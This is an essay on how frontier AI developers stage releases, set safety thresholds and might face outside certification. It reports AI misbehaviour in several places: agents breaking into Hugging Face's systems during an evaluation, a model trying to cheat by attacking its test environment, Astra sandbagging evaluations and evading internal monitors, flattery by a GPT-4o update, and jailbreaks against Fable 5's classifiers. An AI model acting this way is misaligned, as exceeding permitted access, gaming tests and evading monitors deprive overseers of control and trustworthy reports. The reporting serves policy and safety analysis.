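OpenAI gives social reasons for early release as well as technical ones. It says that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people contribute more to the debate about a technology once they have used it. Real use also helped the company write more precise rules about what to forbid. OpenAI calls the launch of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, because people who expected a sudden jump in AI saw it as a setback for safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

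Miles Brundage, who helped write the GPT-2 report and later headed policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that GPT-2 had deserved caution and that releasing it in steps was fully consistent with iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he was also concerned that the burden of proof in the new document subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

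The lack of observed misuse does not settle this dispute, because a precaution can be reasonable when a company takes it and still turn out to have been unnecessary. If OpenAI was too cautious with GPT-2 in 2019, a developer who is unsure about a model should lean towards releasing it. On Brundage's reading, the developer should instead release it in smaller steps, or wait longer between them, until it resolves the doubt.

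The method also depends on AI progress being roughly continuous. When a new model is only slightly more capable than the last, experience with the old one is a fair guide. A sudden gain in a dangerous skill makes that experience much less useful, and attackers may be the first to discover the gain. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi called OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. OpenAI itself describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive", and accepts that some future model may be too risky to release in the usual way. In that case it might limit access to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies that the AI had developed.

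By July 2026 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on control in its account of iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained to work on its own for long periods. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs close monitoring and a way to pause or reverse a release.

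This is good evidence that use reveals faults that testing misses. But OpenAI learned about these faults from a small, closely watched group, so the episode supports starting with limited access and gives little reason to hurry towards general release.

### Ways to stage a release

Each stage of GPT-2's release made a larger version available for anyone to download. Developers now more often stage a release by changing who gets access and what the safeguards allow.

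The first users are often invited testers who agree to look for faults and report them, so the developer learns about serious weaknesses while few people are exposed. But these testers do not behave like ordinary customers. Trusted partners use the model for real work, which shows how it performs in a working organisation and can bring some of its benefits early. A developer can also give the public a restricted version while giving vetted users a fuller one.

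All these methods let the developer choose the first users, and a friendly or uniform group may miss problems that others would find. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report led by researchers at Stanford University, suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could choose them instead. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering finding. Anthropic and OpenAI still mostly make these choices themselves, sometimes in consultation with governments.

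The time between stages matters too. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found no standard interval, but said that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Anthropic opened Cowork to a second group of subscribers four days after the first. In four days a company can notice crashes and obvious misuse, but it can hardly learn how months of use affect people.

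### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave trusted partners access to a model it considered too dangerous to sell to everyone. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. The model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack.

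Finding a software flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. It had no plans to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but hoped to offer models of that class once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try the safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

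The early partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June. That figure does not show how many of the flaws had been fixed. Anthropic acknowledged that people could not check, report and patch flaws as fast as the model found them. It expanded the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

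Anthropic had chosen partners whose software many others depend on. It estimated that, for most of them, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need the best cyber tools, but only about 200 now had them. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A programme of this kind has to reach far more defenders before then, but each new partner is another place where the model could leak or be obtained by people who would misuse it.

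### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic released a new model of the same class on 9 June in two versions. Customers could buy Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with its cyber safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

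Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, customers got essentially the same performance as Mythos 5.

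Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its guardrails. Yet a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for general access, and had described the challenge as making them both strong and precise. One way to reconcile the two statements is that Anthropic gave up precision. It deliberately blocked many harmless requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry, so that it could release the model sooner.

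Some evidence suggested that the safeguards were strong. Outsiders who were offered rewards for finding flaws spent more than 1,000 hours looking, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden help. But the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. It also required customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

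The two-version release made preventing misuse depend much more on the classifiers and on Anthropic's monitoring. To misuse Mythos Preview, someone outside Glasswing first had to get access to it, whereas anyone could buy access to the model behind Fable 5. But the release also let millions of people use the model for ordinary work, and let Anthropic learn from a much wider range of requests.

Vetted access has since become more elaborate. In August Anthropic opened Mythos 5's cyber abilities to more defenders and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers:

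- **Defence access** is for security teams and individual researchers. Anthropic checks their identity and aims to decide within two days.
- **Red team access** is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks on systems to test them. They must show evidence of their security work, and up to 75 people may use it.
- **Specialised access** is for tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

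Anthropic also keeps data on how most participants use the models, because an identity check doesn't reveal what an applicant intends to do. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, which helps it respond to misuse but also gives one company considerable power over who gets the best defensive tools.

### Why defenders gain from going first

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, used game theory to work out whether defenders should get a new model before attackers and, if so, how much earlier. The players are an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and commits to a release plan. It can give the new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender some rounds before the attacker, or withhold it from both. Each round represents a week.

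The defender and attacker then race over the same software flaws for 48 rounds. Each side attempts one step per round, and its AI model determines its chance of success. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine rounds for all users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. It can also work out the flaw from a shipped patch and attack users who have not yet installed the patch.

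When the attacker uses an exploit, the defender loses one unit multiplied by the share of users who are still unprotected, and the attacker gains the same amount. The laboratory's payoff is

U = u − cℓ

Here u is the defender's welfare, a negative number that combines its losses from attacks with a small penalty for each action it takes. The laboratory keeps the model from the attacker for ℓ rounds, at a cost of c per round. It therefore looks for the head start at which one more round would cost it more than the defender would gain.

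When an attacker and a defender have the same model, the attacker has the advantage because it has fewer steps to complete. The average number of rounds a step takes is one divided by its chance of success per round. By the study's estimates, an attacker using Mythos Preview has a 31% chance per round of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of writing an exploit, so it needs about seven rounds on average. A defender using the same model has a 31% chance of finding the flaw, 31% of writing a patch and 37% of testing it successfully. With one more round to ship the patch, it needs about ten. But an attacker who still has the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs almost 12, so a defender who gets Mythos Preview first finishes sooner on average.

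The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare improves to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26.

Landolt and colleagues then varied the success rates at random to reflect uncertainty about them, with 150 draws for each step from one model to the next. Early access for the defender was the best choice in 80 to 95% of draws. These are the results for a single flaw:

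| Old model → new model | Draws in which early access was best | Median head start | Reduction in attacks compared with public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 87% | 25 rounds | 41% |
| o4-mini → Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 rounds | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 rounds | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 rounds | 23% |

In the game, the best head start for the step to Mythos Preview is 12 rounds (84 days) with one flaw and 24 rounds (168 days) with two. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after it announced Glasswing, sooner than either. This does not show that the release was too early, because Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to keep the dangerous cyber abilities from attackers, and the game has no such safeguards. If the classifiers worked, the defenders' head start continued after June.

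The percentages depend on estimated success rates, not observed ones, so they do not measure how likely early access is to be right in the real world. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert, gave them benchmark results and other evidence, and averaged their estimates. The random draws reflect disagreement among the five, but all five run on the same AI model and could share its mistakes. The researchers also assumed a penalty for delay of 0.05 per round, because they had no public data to base it on. A higher penalty shortens the best head start.

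The game also makes simplifying assumptions that favour a head start. The attacker cannot steal the new model or get a similar one from a competing laboratory. The defender always has access to the new model, whereas most real defenders were outside Glasswing. The defender can also see exactly how far the attacker has got. Landolt and colleagues argue that the result does not depend on this last assumption, because the protection comes from the difference in ability. Another simplification exaggerates the danger, because the attacker cares only about damage and ignores its own costs.

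The direction of the result is more convincing than the number of weeks, because a defender with more steps to complete needs extra time whatever the exact rates. Experience in Glasswing fits part of the account. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found. In the game, attacks depend most on how fast the defender writes and tests patches, which matches Anthropic's report that patching had become the bottleneck.

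The game supports giving defenders access first, but gives little support for early release to everyone. It applies to software, where a defender can use the new ability to fix the weakness that an attacker would exploit. Biology has no equivalent of a patch that protects every user within weeks, so a head start may help defenders much less there.

### Releases that a developer cannot undo

Learning from use helps only if a company can act on what it learns. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can reverse a release, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company suspended Fable 5 for all users on 12 June, after a government order, and made it available again on 1 July with an extra classifier. Withdrawing a model can stop further misuse of it, but does not undo harm already done or remove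 abilities that someone has copied into another model.

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up this control. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, Solaiman writes, which cut the first stage short. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

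Transformer's article was about DeepSeek V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in December 2025. DeepSeek said it performed almost as well as the best American models. Its system card did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run some without publishing the results, but outsiders could not tell. Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be truly dangerous, and knew of few concrete cases of serious harm from DeepSeek's models. It still objected to the habit of skipping or hiding tests, arguing that some later model will cross a dangerous threshold and nobody will be able to recall it.

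People who favour open weights argue that publishing them spreads the benefits far beyond the developer's customers. One example, from the Stanford-led report, is adapting models to languages with too little written text to train a model from scratch. Researchers can also study an open model without the developer's permission. OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights partly to help people build detectors for the model's output.

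Supporters of early release also point to marginal risk. If people can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model prevents little harm and deprives honest users of a lot. Several groups had rebuilt GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full version, which supports this view. Developers of closed models also use this argument. When researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic replied that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws.

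The strength of the argument depends on what the developer compares its model with. A hosted model of equal ability comes with refusals, monitoring and the risk of losing one's account, whereas anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards fairly easily. The developer should therefore compare its model with what an attacker can already use without effective safeguards. By that standard, an open model well behind the frontier may add almost no risk, but one that nearly matches the best closed models could add a great deal, even if closed models have already reached the same benchmark scores.

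The review before an open release also has to cover modified versions that the developer would never sell. OpenAI says that anyone sharing weights should consider how a malicious party might modify the model, including by fine-tuning it. Testers can try this by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task. Releasing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, still lets a developer stop before releasing the largest one. Staging the release this way helps only if the dangerous abilities grow gradually with size and the developer waits long enough to see what people do with each version.

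## The case for developers setting their own release thresholds

A company that releases a model in stages still needs a way to decide when the model is too dangerous for the next stage. Each leading developer sets that limit in a policy it writes itself, called a frontier safety framework. Under these policies, if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company will not release it until certain protections are in place.

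### Why developers might be the right people to write the rules

Developers know their models best. They have every checkpoint, the training data, versions that do not refuse requests, and records of what customers did with the last model. METR, by comparison, had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. Developers can also replace a test soon after it stops being informative, whereas a legislature might need years to change one written into law.

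A framework also lets a company make a hard decision before it has a launch to protect. In the last week before a release, customers may be waiting and a competitor may have just launched. A safety employee who objects then is asking colleagues to delay something they have spent months on. If the company adopted a rule a year earlier, that employee only has to show that the rule applies. Other departments also have a reason to build any safeguard the rule requires early, because they know the launch will depend on it.

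Anthropic's work against jailbreaks needed help from researchers, production engineers, staff who handle customer complaints, and partners who sell Claude on other platforms, many of whom had other priorities. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy gave them a common goal. The employee who later led the policy's rewrite believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like it, though he is unsure the result was worth all the effort. OpenAI similarly says that in June 2025, as its models approached its threshold for dangerous ability in biology, it strengthened safeguards, did more testing and tightened security.

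Company practice can also become the basis of law, because lawmakers find it easier to require a precaution that several companies already take. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two places where this has begun. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. It also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

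OpenAI responded to these laws in May with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The company said at the time that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. But the new document is the one OpenAI designates as its framework under the Californian law, so the company may face no fine for breaking a promise that appears only in the older one.

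### How the three frameworks work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks the abilities that could cause such harm in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself, and sets two thresholds for each, called High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving novices meaningful help with making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon.

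OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, then runs the tests before release. It treats the scores as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can also ask for deeper studies by outside experts. If the model has reached a threshold, a second report describes how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this, and how well they work. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or adding more.

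OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at its High level. A model at its Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level.

At OpenAI, a test score never stops a launch by itself. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the score against everything else it knows, and the company's leadership can reject the group's advice. This flexibility is useful when a test is misleading, but it also lets people explain away a result they don't like.

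OpenAI's earlier rule sounded stricter. In 2024 OpenAI promised not to release a model above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought its score back down to Medium. The 2025 version dropped the two lowest risk levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its operations, and moved persuasion out of the framework. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer and praised its attention to misalignment during internal use, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

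Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023 and originally required a fixed set of protections at each level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies more on published argument. Anthropic still has capability thresholds, but it also publishes Risk Reports, such as the one from August 2026, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which describes the protections it plans to build.

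The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, is closer to OpenAI's framework. DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level. Once a model reaches that level, staff must write a safety case before the company releases it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical, in three areas | Levels for weapons (CB-1 and CB-2) and for automated AI research | Critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
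| Tests | Automated tests, then expert studies if needed | Capability and alignment tests | Early-warning tests |
| What a dangerous model requires | Safeguards before release, or during development at Critical | Safeguards that support the argument in the Risk Report | Security measures and a safety case |
| Reviewers | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside review of some reports | Internal governance body |
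| Final decision | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance body |

All three companies keep the final decision inside the company.

### OpenAI's promised rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change its framework. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the company also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI needs a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework.

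The July incident exposed a basic weakness of if-then rules, which is that a company may never apply the safeguards its own rules require if it misjudges a model's abilities. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

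OpenAI's new monitoring depends less on such a judgement. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%.

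By November OpenAI was describing a wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), with three stages (research, use by employees, and release to customers) and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The document also says that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions. In the 2025 framework, the group reviews test results for every covered model before release, so "may" could reflect a weaker rule or just looser wording.

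OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework itself by late November 2026. It still used the old ratings on 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had rated the model's predecessor High.

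### What happens when a rival is less careful

A company that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to one that doesn't, in which case the danger still reaches the public. All three developers have allowed for this. Google DeepMind has written that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's more detailed clause allows it to lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

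OpenAI could easily keep its safeguards stronger than those of a rival that had almost none, so the restraint comes mainly from the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. The public announcement is a real check, because a company would find it embarrassing to make. But OpenAI can take competitors into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are adequate, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose, and the framework does not require a public announcement for that.

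Anthropic had promised to pause if it did not have the safeguards a model required, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that promise. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The employee who led the rewrite explained his reasons publicly, speaking for himself. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be so capable that the old policy would require protecting them from theft by state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He thought a pause would do little good because other companies would carry on.

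A pause might still be worthwhile if it persuaded governments to act. But he argued that a developer can spend a long time unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025, when it adopted stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought that if a company stopped work on such inconclusive evidence, people would mostly see it as a false alarm.

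He also thought strict rules could make safety work worse. When a requirement seems unreasonable, staff may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. The most demanding security targets were so difficult to meet that the choice was between attempts that would probably fail and small improvements that would not meet the targets.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. Employees had told outsiders that the policy bound the company, and some critics said people had made career decisions on that basis. If the promise had always depended on what competitors did, Anthropic could have written it that way. The critics argued that a promise to pause means little if the company can delete it whenever its leaders decide that pausing is a bad idea.

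Critics also objected that Anthropic treated the lack of political support for a slowdown as something it could not change. They argued that a leading developer that cannot safely stop alone could say so publicly and campaign for everyone to stop together. Some pointed out that the people making these decisions stood to become very rich if the company kept growing.

The policy had always allowed for revision, and METR had suggested an escape clause when it first proposed such policies in 2023. Under METR's clause, a company could continue if others posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted the alternatives, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's change included no such admission, and its author did not think the risk from current models was high.

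His reasons for the change may be sound, but they weaken the argument that a rule made early will hold when it becomes expensive. Anthropic removed this rule as the expense became apparent. The company can still pause releases by choice, as it did with new general releases in November 2026, but customers and governments can't rely on that in advance as they could on a binding rule.

### How the frameworks scored

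Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They adapted and weighted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. For each company and criterion, the researchers gave a percentage score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

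Anthropic scored highest in the study at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, especially when judged by the standards of industries with decades of practice. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by a team that included one of the study's authors, and other experts might weight the criteria differently.

It is fairer to compare AI companies with what their peers have already agreed to do. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the best combined score is 75%. A lack of scientific knowledge doesn't excuse this gap, because other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of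 the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unforeseen risks. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who can veto a release. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear explanation.

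The study measures what companies have written down, so a firm with a vague policy and excellent staff would score badly. It measures whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scores involve some subjective judgement. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that predates the February 2026 rewrite.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may do more to help companies improve their own practice than to help outsiders hold them to account. Anthropic's experience with jailbreaks fits this view, because its policy changed what people inside the company did even though nobody outside could have enforced it.

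### The Bing test

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most powerful models. In 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the test public in June 2024 when he described it to The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it.

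The board could review only what people brought to it. Outsiders had no list of its decisions, so they could not have noticed that one was missing, and they learned of it only from a former employee. OpenAI's 2025 framework makes it somewhat easier for employees to catch a similar omission. OpenAI now documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations and report suspected violations, but the framework does not give the public the same information.

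### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Under the framework, a model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

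OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the material in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

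OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak programme. The ordinary version refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters to catch requests that the model doesn't refuse. It expected these protections to block some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this includes work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security flaws.

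OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident. It gave the model very hard tasks and left open a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, disclosed that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

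The framework worked to the extent that OpenAI gave Astra a rating that brought extra duties, delayed parts of its development and restricted its most dangerous abilities. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule to stop developing Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place.

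In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Without an updated version, outsiders have no published standard for Critical safeguards to compare Astra's with. They have OpenAI's description of the safeguards and its conclusion that these "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

Customers can test what the version they buy refuses to do, and the selected testers can check some of the claims about its cyber abilities. Neither group can inspect how OpenAI protected the model during training. The Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but pointed out that the company had both set the Critical threshold and assessed the model against it. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the rating matches any other developer's.

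### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced it was delaying the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Associated Press (2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. In mid-November, OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model it had held back.

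OpenAI's decision to stop the release of a new product is the best evidence that a developer will do so on its own judgement. The company gave up, at least for a while, the income from a product that seems to have been better at finishing work. But it was also under unusual public pressure. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, and it announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

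Outsiders can verify only that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale. Jain did not give a test result or a limit that the model had failed to meet. OpenAI's explanation was also about the model's conduct, whereas the High and Critical thresholds measure ability. Staff evidently had a standard for conduct strict enough to stop a launch, but OpenAI has not published it in a form that others can apply. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company would make the same decision about the next model, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed.

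OpenAI has since argued that companies should not have to set these limits alone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late November, it complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first would require developers to show that they can still monitor their models. Common rules would help OpenAI commercially because they would also restrict its rivals. Someone other than the developer would have to check that each company followed them.

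## The case for outside testers with the power to block a release

A developer that reviews its own model has a conflict of interest. It earns money by selling the model, and its safety staff work for the managers who want to sell it. Even careful, honest staff may give their company the benefit of the doubt when they choose a test, interpret a score or decide whether a safeguard is good enough. Each judgement may be only slightly too generous, but together they can lead to a release that a neutral reviewer would have refused. People outside the company bear much of any harm that follows.

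Outside testing does not remove this conflict if the developer can ignore the result. METR tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needed METR's agreement to release its model. A tester who can publish freely can embarrass a developer, which is sometimes enough to stop a release, but one with the power to block can also stop a company that is willing to accept the embarrassment.

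The power to block a release would change how developers treat testers. A company risks little by showing its weaknesses to a tester who can only give advice, but it would have a reason to show as little as possible to one who could stop the launch. Testers with that power therefore also need a legal right to see the model and the evidence about it.

### What certification does for aircraft and medicines

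In the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly a new design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree at the start which safety rules apply and how the company will show that the design meets each one, by calculation, ground test or test flight. The FAA then examines the evidence. Each finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness, and a significant change to the design needs new approval.

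Medicines go through a longer process. A company tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then usually in three phases of human trials, which grow from a few dozen people to hundreds or thousands. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and can refuse approval. It approves a drug for a stated use, and can later demand more studies or withdraw approval. In both industries, the company has to prove its case before it can sell the product.

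Both regulators depend on evidence from the companies they regulate, and the FAA lets some manufacturers' employees make findings on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, showed the weakness of this arrangement. Two crashes killed 346 people, and investigators found that FAA staff had lacked complete information about the flight-control software involved in both. The FAA's power to block the aircraft had not made up for that missing information, but after the crashes it allowed the agency to ground every 737 MAX in the country for 20 months, until Boeing had fixed the fault.

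Frontier AI would be harder to certify than the products of either industry because researchers have not agreed on a set of tests or a pass mark. Aviation regulators can check a design against a failure rate that engineers know how to estimate, but an AI regulator could order a company to test its model without being able to say what result was good enough.

AI products also change much faster than aircraft, sometimes almost daily. If every change needed a certificate, either the updates would stop or the certificate would become a formality. A regulator would have to decide which changes need one, and developers have not settled which changes need review under their own procedures.

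A drug has a stated use, but a frontier model has almost unlimited uses, so no tester could certify it as safe for all of them. A tester could certify only that the model stays within a limit for certain listed harms. Testing a model also differs from inspecting a metal part because some of these harms are deliberate, and attackers will keep trying to get past the model's safeguards after the tests are over.

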